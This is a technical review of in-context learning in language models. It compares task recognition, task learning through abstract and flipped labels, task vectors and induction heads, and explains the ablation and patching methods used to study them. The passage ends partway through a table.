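# Is in-context learning one ability or several? Task recognition, task vectors and pattern copying in language models

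## In-context learning and the mechanisms proposed for it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from material in its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training has set, stay exactly as they were. The standard case is a short list of solved examples with an unsolved one at the end:

```
The soup was cold -> bar
We laughed the whole evening -> foo
The room smelled of smoke -> bar
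Best holiday in years -> foo
The train was late again ->
```

Each solved line is a demonstration, the last line is the query, and together they form a few-shot prompt. A capable model continues the prompt with "bar". In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave prompts of this form to three models with three to four billion parameters. These models are small by 2026 standards, but even they favored the right label.

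Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, would not have taught these models to connect "foo" with a pleasant evening. The usual way to teach a model such a labelling is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights and typically needs thousands of labelled examples. Here four examples are enough, and the weights don't change. Whatever the model has picked up exists only in its activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it processes the text. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the models' preference reversed, which shows that the answer depends on how the prompt pairs sentences with labels.

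It has been in doubt from the start whether "learning" is the right word for in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the phenomenon famous with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and they chose terms that left the question open. They describe a spectrum that runs from recognising a task the model already met in training, perhaps in another format, to acquiring a skill from scratch. They reason that translation must come from training, while using a made-up word after one definition looks more like learning on the spot. They add that GPT-3's place on the spectrum may vary from task to task, which hints that in-context learning may be more than one ability.

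### Two measures under one name

Brown and colleagues measured few-shot performance by giving the model K demonstrations and a query, with no weight updates, and scoring its answer. K was usually between 10 and 100, as many as fit into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also ran each task with one demonstration and with none, only an instruction. This comparison matters because a model with a high few-shot score may have done just as well without the demonstrations. Only the improvement that the prompt brings counts as in-context learning. In the GPT-3 family, that improvement often grew with model size, because few-shot scores rose faster than scores without demonstrations.

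Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the same name for something broader, the fact that a model predicts text better the more of it has gone before. Their unit is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score compares a late token with an early one, averaged over many texts:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{500} - \ell_{50}\right]$$

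If a model gives the correct token a probability of 5% at position 50 and 10% at position 500, the loss falls from about 3.0 to 2.3 and the score is −0.7. A lower score means the model benefits more from context. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of positions is somewhat arbitrary. They used position 50 because a text's language and type are usually clear by then, and position 500 because it is near the end of their 512-token texts. They reached the same conclusions with other positions.

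The loss measure doesn't require anyone to choose tasks, but it therefore counts every way that context improves prediction. For example, a novel that introduces a character on its first page makes her name easier to predict later, and the score includes that improvement. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that this measure and few-shot accuracy can respond to different parts of a model, so they suggest calling the loss measure "token-loss difference". This report adopts that name and uses "in-context learning" to mean learning from demonstrations, although language models also adapt to instructions, role play and much else in a prompt.

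### The parts that carry information

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Layers don't replace its contents; they add to them. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, and leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

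$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The MLP, a small network inside each layer, works on every position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. Information about the first line of the prompt can therefore reach the final arrow, where the model produces its answer, only if attention heads carry it there, directly or in stages. For this reason, theories of in-context learning focus largely on attention heads. Pythia 6.9B, one of the models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, has 1,024 of them in 32 layers.

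Each head performs a soft lookup. At the current position $t$ it computes a search vector $q_t$, and for every available position $s$ a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. It then weighs the positions by how well their keys fit the search vector and collects their values in proportion:

$$a_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_s a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

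Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The vector $q_t$ is also called a "query", but this is different from the query at the end of a prompt. The keys determine which positions a head reads from, and the values determine what it retrieves, so the two can vary independently. A circuit is a group of heads and MLPs that work together on some behaviour, along with the connections between them.

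### One task in three variants

The proposed mechanisms depend on different features of the prompt. Small changes to the opening example show these differences. Each row here has two demonstrations but represents a longer prompt with more of the same kind.

| Variant | Demonstrations | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated query | The soup was cold -> bar; We laughed the whole evening -> foo | The soup was cold -> | bar |
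| Familiar task | The soup was cold -> negative; We laughed the whole evening -> positive | The train was late again -> | negative |
| New labels | The soup was cold -> bar; We laughed the whole evening -> foo | The train was late again -> | bar |

Copying is the simplest proposal. An induction head, the component central to Olsson and colleagues' account, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Matching only the current token fails even on the repeated query, because that token is an arrow and an arrow precedes every label in the prompt. But their definition also lets the match include other recent tokens. The sequence "cold ->" has occurred once before, followed by "bar", so the head can copy "bar" without distinguishing complaints from compliments. The query about the late train has no such match, so an exact copier would produce one of the labels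 in the list, because labels follow arrows. With two equally frequent labels, it would be right about half the time.

Olsson and colleagues suspect that large models also have a "fuzzy" version, which matches on resemblance instead of identity. A head that treated late trains and cold soup as similar could answer all three variants, but its accuracy would depend on which kind of resemblance it used. In an example from *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024), a review despises a show for its lack of originality, while the demonstration with the most similar wording adores the show despite its lack of originality. A head that matched on wording would copy the wrong label.

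Recognition needs no resemblance between the query and any single demonstration. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define task recognition as identifying the task from the inputs and the labels without using the information about which goes with which. Formally, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

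where the right-hand side has the sentences and the labels as two separate collections. That is enough for the familiar task. Short remarks about soup and evenings, together with the words "positive" and "negative", suggest sentiment classification, and the model can apply what it already knows. Researchers call this reliance on the ordinary meaning of the label words the semantic prior.

The same definition shows where recognition must fail. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations leaves the right-hand side of the equation unchanged, so no mechanism that satisfies it can give answers that depend on which label is paired with which input. In both variants with "foo" and "bar", such a mechanism could identify these two words as the possible answers, which is label-space recognition, but it would then have to guess between them. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*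 (Wei et al., 2023) uses "foo" and "bar" because they remove the semantic prior, so a model can succeed only by using the input-label pairs.

Pan and colleagues call that second achievement task learning. The term describes what the new-labels variant requires but, as they acknowledge, leaves open how a model does it. A model might run something like a learning algorithm over the demonstrations, or it might map the pattern back onto concepts from pretraining, in which case task learning would be an advanced form of recognition.

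Another proposal is that the model forms a compact internal summary of the task from the demonstrations, something like "mark complaints as bar", and applies it to the query. A task vector is a hidden state that makes the model perform the task when it is taken from a prompt with demonstrations and inserted into another prompt. A function vector is similar, but is built by summing the average outputs of a few selected heads. A summary of this kind could work in every row of the table, provided it can hold the pairing of labels. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that injecting a single vector confines the model to a very restricted class of mappings, too narrow for one-to-one correspondences in general. In its tests on converting letters to uppercase, task vectors produced the right letter but did not distinguish upper case from lower.

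A prompt with one deliberately inconsistent label would distinguish some of these proposals. Suppose that "The soup was cold" is labeled "foo", every other complaint is labeled "bar", and the query repeats the soup sentence. A model that copies the label from the exact match would answer "foo", while one that applies a summary of the general rule would answer "bar".

The number of proposed mechanisms is open to argument. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts two for large language models, induction heads and the retrieval of latent task representations, which groups task recognition with task vectors. This grouping has some merit, since a recognised task must be represented somehow inside the model. But task recognition is a claim about which information in the prompt the model uses, while a task vector is a claim about where the model stores the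 result. A task vector could also hold a mapping that the model has just worked out from the example pairs.

### Switching parts off and moving activations

Researchers intervene inside the model because its answers alone can't always show which mechanism produced them. On the new-labels variant, for example, a fuzzy copier and a task summary both produce "bar".

Ablation disables a component and measures the change in performance. The crudest version replaces the component's output with zeros, which can push the network into states it never normally enters. Most work on in-context learning instead uses mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, this deletes only the information that varies across the set. If every prompt in the set is a sentiment-labelling task, the average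 output of a head that signals "this is a sentiment task" still carries that signal, and the experimenter may conclude that the head plays no part in identifying the task. Averaging over many different tasks would remove that signal too. Careful studies also ablate randomly chosen heads for comparison, since damage anywhere in a network can lower its performance.

Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two sentences, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter

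1. runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations,
2. runs it on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one,
3. checks how far the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and
4. repeats this for other activations.

Both sentences are in English and ask for a location, so a component that handles only those features shows no effect. The method traces only the difference between the two prompts. For in-context learning, the pair might be the foo/bar prompt and a copy with the labels swapped. The activations that flip the answer then carry the identity of the labels.

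The direction of patching matters. Moving an activation from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while moving one from a corrupted prompt into an intact one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Barez and colleagues give scores for both ideas in terms of ablation. With $M$ for performance and $S$ for the set of components under test,

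$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{full})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{full})}$$

If accuracy on a translation task drops from 90% to 30% when some heads are off, their necessity is about 0.67.

Neither score implies the other, and this matters for in-context learning. If copying and a task summary could each produce the answer alone, removing either would have little effect, and both would look unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real cases of this sort, in which backup heads compensate when the usual ones are off. The compensation tends to be partial, about 70% in the study they mention, so some of the effect remains visible. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component normally does nothing. Patching results are also established only for the kind of prompts used, so a head that matters for foo/bar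 sentiment may not matter for translation.

### What a mechanism could show about an ability

People infer the ability to learn in context from scores on tasks such as sentiment labelling, translation and producing antonyms, rather than observing it directly. The ability is supposed to explain those scores and predict new ones. An ability attributed in this way is a capability construct. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers infer traits such as openness to experience from answers to questionnaires. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that most capabilities people ascribe to language models are theoretical properties rather than directly measurable attributes, and that claims about them need the kind of support that test theory requires.

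*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two parts of the evidence needed to support a construct. Measurements of the same construct should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with measurements of other constructs (discriminant validity). If scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, there is little reason to attribute them to mathematical ability rather than general test performance. Likewise, if in-context learning is one construct, models that do well on one few-shot task should tend to do well on others, beyond what their general ability would predict.

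Barez and colleagues explain that circuit researchers, by contrast, in practice define a capability as a dataset of prompts that exercise it, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. A circuit for foo/bar sentiment prompts is therefore, strictly, a circuit for those prompts. To call it "the mechanism of in-context learning", researchers need a further argument about what else belongs to the ability.

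Human arithmetic offers a parallel. Someone may know 7 × 8 by heart and work out 37 × 48 on paper. These are different processes, and an injury or poor schooling could damage one without the other. Yet a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can multiply may reasonably use a single test, and the written method uses the memorized tables at every step.

The discovery of several mechanisms leaves open whether in-context learning is one ability or several. Copying, task recognition and task representations might be separate abilities that share a name because the same style of prompt elicits them all. In that case, a model could be strong in one and weak in another, and disabling the components behind one would leave the others intact. Or they might be alternative ways of carrying out a single ability, or stages of it, as when a model identifies the task, builds a summary of it and then looks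 up the label.

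## Prompt experiments: recognising a known task and learning a new mapping

The simplest way to test whether in-context learning is one ability or several is to change the prompt and compare scores. This requires no access to a model's internals, so researchers could run these experiments even on GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI kept private.

### Random labels and the replies

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the 16 texts in each prompt but replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels, so a complaint about cold soup could be labelled "positive". Scores fell only slightly, though they should have fallen sharply if the models learned the task from the text-label pairs. Across up to 26 datasets and six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, nearly every model lost between 0 and 5 percentage points. The average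 loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Even labels that were all wrong sometimes did little harm. On multiple-choice questions, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement from demonstrations.

To find out where the improvement came from, Min and colleagues altered other parts of the prompt. Replacing the texts with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Giving only texts or only labels helped little or not at all. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show what the texts are like, which labels are possible and how to lay out an answer, while the mapping from text to label comes from pretraining. Their findings suggest that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt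 if learning means capturing the input-label correspondence in the examples, but that they do if it includes adapting to the inputs, the labels and the format.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over datasets conceal large differences. They varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the accuracy $y$:

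$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Across 17 classification datasets, the slope $\beta_1$ was about 0.31, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered performance by about 0.31 points. On a two-label task, where random labels are right half the time, this implies a loss of about 15 points, several times what Min and colleagues reported. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest on hate speech.

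The datasets with slopes near zero were ones on which the model did little or no better than guessing. A model that can't do a task has little accuracy to lose, so some of the insensitivity to labels may reflect failure at the task rather than reliance on pretraining. Min and colleagues note that several of their models did not significantly beat guessing on many datasets when predicting labels directly. Their main results use a different method, which scores each label by how probable the text is given that label. Yoo and colleagues found that this method makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels.

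Accuracy can also hide an effect because it depends only on which label the model ranks first. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measures the probability of the correct label instead. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, random labels lowered LLaMA-2-70B's average log-likelihood by 0.51, which means the correct label received roughly 60% of the probability it received after correct demonstrations. The drop was 0.20 for the much smaller Falcon-7B, although its accuracy hardly changed.

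They also had models identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that could not have appeared in pretraining. All but one of the models did better than chance. This is the clearest evidence that models use the pairs, because a model that only recognised the task would not know how either author writes and could not have beaten chance.

Shuffled labels still do little harm in some newer settings. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that take audio as input and found that shuffling hurt transcription but had little effect on two other tasks, one with four possible labels and one with two. With so few labels, a model can nearly identify the task from the label words alone.

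### Separating recognition from learning

When the labels are correct, a model can both recognise the task and learn the mapping, so a good score doesn't show which it relied on. Pan and colleagues used three kinds of prompt to separate the two.

| Condition | A demonstration might read | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The soup was cold. The sentiment is negative | The meaning of the labels and the pairing |
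| Random | The soup was cold. The sentiment is positive | The meaning of the labels |
| Abstract | The soup was cold. 1 | The pairing |

They randomly reassigned numbers to classes for each abstract prompt, because they had found that even "0" is biased towards the negative class. They also dropped phrases such as "The sentiment is", which would identify the task. They ran all three conditions with 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations on three model families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). The 16 datasets covered sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and logical relations between sentences.

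Task recognition appeared even in the smallest models and improved little with more parameters or more demonstrations. With random labels and eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance and the smallest OPT model about 5. With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steeply. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. LLaMA-65B also improved, but stayed below its score with correct labels.

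The accuracies of the smallest and largest GPT-3 models on a dataset of hateful tweets give an idea of the sizes involved:

| Model | Condition | 8 demonstrations | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Random | 52% | 51% | 48% |
| 350 million | Abstract | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| 350 million | Gold | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| 175 billion | Random | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| 175 billion | Abstract | 55% | 60% | 64% |
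| 175 billion | Gold | 59% | 64% | 66% |

Pan and colleagues used only 150 test examples per dataset for GPT-3, so a difference of a few points between two results could be due to chance. But the large model's improvement with abstract labels also appears in the average over all 16 datasets.

Performance improved faster for sentiment than for logical relations between sentences, which are harder to judge. A low abstract score may therefore mean that a model failed to find one particular mapping, rather than that it can't learn any.

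The random condition also doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Its prompts include questions such as "Is this hate speech?", and Pan and colleagues compare the scores with guessing. Some of what they count as recognition may therefore come from the question alone, which would not be in-context learning by the definition used here.

Random prompts also keep the correct set of labels, so label-space recognition contributes to the score, and its influence can be strong. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters when all demonstrations carried the same label. When the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words, which shows that they had picked up which answers the prompt allowed.

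### Flipped labels

Abstract labels remove the semantic prior, whereas flipped labels make it conflict with the demonstrations. With flipped labels, every complaint in the prompt is labelled "positive" and every compliment "negative". Wei, Lu and colleagues, who also tested the abstract labels "foo" and "bar", ran the flipped-label experiment with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score below 50% on a two-label task.

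The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the reversed mapping on more than three quarters of the queries. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than chance, and small models in the other families changed little. Wei, Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a semantic prior emerges with scale. Larger models were also better at using unrelated labels, but the size required varied with the task. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the one with 540 billion scored well above it.

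The two tests can give different results for the same model. The largest GPT-3 model learned abstract labels in Pan and colleagues' experiments but could not overturn familiar ones here, so Wei, Lu and colleagues class it as "small". Instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) increases the difference. It raised PaLM-8B's score on unrelated labels by 9.6 points, but the tuned PaLM models never followed flipped labels more often than chance. Untuned ones did, and their accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%. Learning a mapping therefore differs from preferring it to a contrary prior, and a flipped-label score depends on both.

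Kossen and colleagues dispute the clean division by size. In their experiments, smaller models also responded to flipped labels, and large models did not fully overcome their prior. The large models' accuracy on the flipped mapping rose above chance, but they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing this gap.

Tests on newer models have not settled the matter. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few demonstrations can't override label meanings in models of this size, and cites a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match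 both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

The accuracies are more informative. On a two-label task, 47.4% correct means that 52.6% of the answers followed the flipped mapping, so the demonstrations and the prior roughly cancelled out. Sentiment accuracy dropped by only 5 to 10 points with one demonstration but by more than 40 with eight. Krishna Kumar tried no more than eight demonstrations, and more might have outweighed the prior.

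*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports more success with models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. Every model it covers learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the text in the prompt. Some of these were state space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at it through attention. Given these results and those of Kossen and colleagues, it is unlikely that models start to override the prior at one fixed size. The size needed probably depends on the task, the number of demonstrations and the strength of the prior.

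### Competition during pretraining

Comparisons between finished models don't show how recognition and learning develop inside one model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, therefore gave random and abstract prompts to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They used 11 models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and, for each, 16 checkpoints plus the final model. From one checkpoint to the next, they calculated the changes

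$$\Delta TR_i = \text{Acc}^{\text{rand}}_{i+1} - \text{Acc}^{\text{rand}}_i, \qquad \Delta TL_i = \text{Acc}^{\text{abs}}_{i+1} - \text{Acc}^{\text{abs}}_i$$

where $TR$ stands for task recognition and $TL$ for task learning. An interval counts as competition if one score rises and the other falls, both by more than one percentage point. The intensity is the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise. If recognition loses 2 points while learning gains 4, the intensity is 0.5.

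Wang and colleagues found such intervals in every model they checked, and in some models the intervals made up more than half of pretraining. The average intensity of competition correlated at −0.591 with the final model's few-shot performance, so models with less competition tended to perform better. Competition was also weaker in larger models of the Pythia family, with one exception. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has enough neurons to use separate ones for each ability.

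That explanation goes beyond the data. The correlation rests on about a dozen models at most, which differ in size and training data. Size alone could both reduce competition and improve performance. Within a training run the relation was even reversed, with few-shot performance rising in 78% of the competitive intervals for MiniCPM-2B and in 57% for Amber-7B. Two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the existence of competitive intervals is weak evidence of a trade-off.

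There is firmer evidence that the two scores usually peak at different points in training. Wang and colleagues therefore combined the checkpoint that was best at recognition with the one best at learning. In one comparison, two small models combined this way outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

### Learning without familiar material

Abstract labels disguise a task's outputs but not its inputs. A film review is still ordinary language, and a model may already represent its sentiment before it sees any demonstration. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026, removes more of this help by using nine formal tasks with as little natural language in the data as possible. In one, the model must decide whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros. In others, it must decide whether a string contains "abcabb"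 or whether a series of moves leads out of a maze.

The standard for learning comes from computational learning theory. A learner that has seen examples from a distribution $P$ must, with high probability, also keep its error below some bound on inputs from another distribution $Q$. To test this, de Wynter gave four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) up to 100 demonstrations and then moved the test inputs away from the demonstrations in steps. The main results include 1.89 million predictions per model.

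Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and often peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful in a typical few-shot prompt. When de Wynter replaced the words of the instruction with random ones, accuracy started low but came close to the level reached with the meaningful instruction as more demonstrations were added. The models must have gained something from the demonstrations, since the instruction no longer identified the task.

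The gains varied by task. The best average accuracy for finding "abcabb" was 94%, close to the maximum of 95% set by de Wynter's deliberate mislabelling of 5% of the data. For solving mazes it was 63%, even though a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do either task. Conventional methods sometimes did better. On the even-zeros task, a small neural network reached 95%, while the language models' best average was 80%. Accuracy also fell as the test inputs differed more from the demonstrations, most steeply with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one.

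On a task that involved completing a path through a maze, prompts with two demonstrations and no instruction had an average accuracy of 9%, far below what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Accuracy can be this low because de Wynter counts answers in the wrong format as errors. Part of the later rise to 77% must therefore come from learning the answer format.

One variation conflicts with the collapse that *In-Context Fixation* reports. When all its demonstrations had the negative label, GPT-4o did as well as before or better on average, although its results varied more. GPT-4o is a much more capable model, and most of de Wynter's prompts describe the task in words, so it may have relied on the description, since negative examples alone give little information about what makes an example positive.

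De Wynter did not test reasoning models, which produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. He expects them to do better but to remain brittle. The results describe models from 2023 and 2024 rather than the strongest of 2026. They still show that a model's success at learning one new mapping does not reliably predict its success at another, even when the tasks are formally similar.

### One process or two?

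Pan and colleagues' curves establish that recognition and learning succeed under different conditions. This has practical value, since anyone who invents new label names for a small model should expect trouble. It doesn't follow that the model contains two mechanisms, because a single process that adds up evidence could produce the same curves. Suppose a model chooses between two labels according to

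$$\log \frac{p(\text{correct label})}{p(\text{other label})} = a + Kb$$

where $a$ is the support that comes from the meaning of the labels and $b$ is the average support from each of $K$ demonstrations. Random labels favour neither answer on average, which leaves $a$. Abstract labels have no helpful meaning, which leaves $Kb$. Flipped labels reverse the sign of $b$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.1$, the probability of the correct label (the ordinary one, in the flipped case) is as follows:

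| Labels in the prompt | Total support | 8 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | $a + Kb$ | 94% | 99% |
| Random | $a$ | 88% | 88% |
| Abstract | $Kb$ | 69% | 96% |
| Flipped | $a - Kb$ | 77% | 23% |

The recognition curve is flat, the learning curve overtakes it, and enough flipped labels reverse the answer. A larger model would only need a larger $b$. Bayesian explanations of in-context learning have this form if they treat each demonstration as independent evidence.

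The same process can even produce competition. Random labels cancel out only on average, so in any single prompt one label will tend to get more support by chance. With 32 demonstrations and $b = 0.1$, this imbalance almost never outweighs $a$, but if training raises $b$ to 0.3, it does in about one prompt in nine. The model then does better with abstract labels and worse with random ones, although only the weight it gives to the demonstrations has changed.

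The formula is too simple. It ignores the order of the demonstrations, but Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to labels near the query. It also predicts that certainty about a flipped mapping will keep growing with more demonstrations, but they found that it plateaus. Giving demonstrations less weight the further they are from the query would fix both problems without a second process, because order would then matter and the total support would level off.

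A single learning curve may also combine the effects of several mechanisms, so the opposite error is just as easy to make. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that labelled examples similar to the query can be used to classify it without a language model. The study therefore includes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives the query the label of the most similar examples. A fuzzy copying head would work in much the same way, and its scores on abstract labels could match those of a task vector.

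If $a$ and $b$ depend on separate parts of a model, disabling some components should lower scores with abstract labels but not with random labels, and disabling others should do the reverse.

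## How induction heads copy patterns, and how far copying reaches

Copying is a good place to start looking for separable parts of in-context learning because it is the only proposed mechanism that researchers have read directly from a model's weights, at least in very small models. It is also the basis of the strongest claim for a single mechanism, Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that a flexible form of copying accounts for most in-context learning.

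### From A B C A to B

Suppose a text reads A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. A model that repeats patterns should predict B next, because B followed A last time. An attention head in the first layer can't make this prediction alone. It compares the current token with the key at each earlier position, and the key at B holds information only about B, not about the A just before it.

Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

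1. A previous-token head attends, at every position, to the position just before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. B now carries a mark that means "preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A searches for a position whose mark matches A. It finds B and copies B's own identity into the prediction.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Does the mark match the current token, A? |
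|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

In symbols, let $e_s$ be the vector for the token at position $s$. If we leave out rescaling and information about position, the residual stream after the first step is

$$x_s = e_s + W_{\text{prev}}\, e_{s-1}$$

where $W_{\text{prev}}$ is the matrix through which the previous-token head writes the mark. The induction head at position $t$ then scores position $s$ by comparing the current token with that mark:

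$$\text{match}(t,s) = \frac{(W_Q\, e_t)\cdot(W_K W_{\text{prev}}\, e_{s-1})}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the search vector and the keys. Training shapes the matrices so that the score is high when the tokens at $t$ and $s-1$ are the same. With the resulting attention weights $a_{t,s}$, the head copies what it finds:

$$\text{output}_t = W_O W_V \sum_s a_{t,s}\, e_s$$

If the score is 5 for B and 0 for the other three positions, B receives about 98% of the attention.

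The circuit doesn't store which token follows which, so it also works for token pairs that never occurred in training, such as an invented surname in a novel. Some induction heads match several preceding tokens instead of one, as the repeated soup query requires.

### Finding the heads with random tokens

Because of this generality, researchers can test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, which are predictable only from the repetition. On ordinary text, a head might instead predict a word correctly because the word is common in that position.

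To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives to the tokens that followed the current token in earlier repeats. Its copying score, from −1 to 1, measures how much the head's output favours the token it attends to over other tokens. Heads that both match prefixes and copy count as induction heads.

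Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, used a simpler version with 32 random tokens that occur twice:

$$s_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=33}^{64} a_{i,\,i-31}$$

For example, the token at position 40 first occurred at position 8, so an induction head should attend to position 9, which is 31 places back.

### What changes when the heads appear

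Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after a few billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the gap between the loss on early tokens and the lower loss on late tokens grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, the gap never grew much.

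The predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys", but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This evidence covers all model sizes but is correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. They also had only 14 or 15 training snapshots for their larger models, so the coincidence in timing is less striking there.

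The abruptness may come from the first step of the circuit. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a single attention layer that only had to copy the previous token. With softmax, the loss dropped suddenly once the training set reached about 300 sequences, whereas without softmax the copying pattern developed gradually. We would therefore expect previous-token copying to emerge suddenly in an ordinary transformer, which uses softmax, whether or not other abilities depend on it.

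For causal evidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This change replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with the change developed the improvement, which ordinary one-layer models lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Easy access to the previous token is therefore enough to produce the improvement in very small models, but the result doesn't rule out additional mechanisms in large ones.

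Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time in models with one to six layers. In models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Ablating induction heads also reduced the difference in small models with MLPs, but they consider this only suggestive evidence that these heads account for most of it, because MLPs and heads can interact.

Ablating most other heads made the token-loss difference larger. Olsson and colleagues attribute this to weaker ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that context can help predict. A worse model can therefore appear better at in-context learning on this measure.

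| Evidence | Kind | Models |
|---|---|---|
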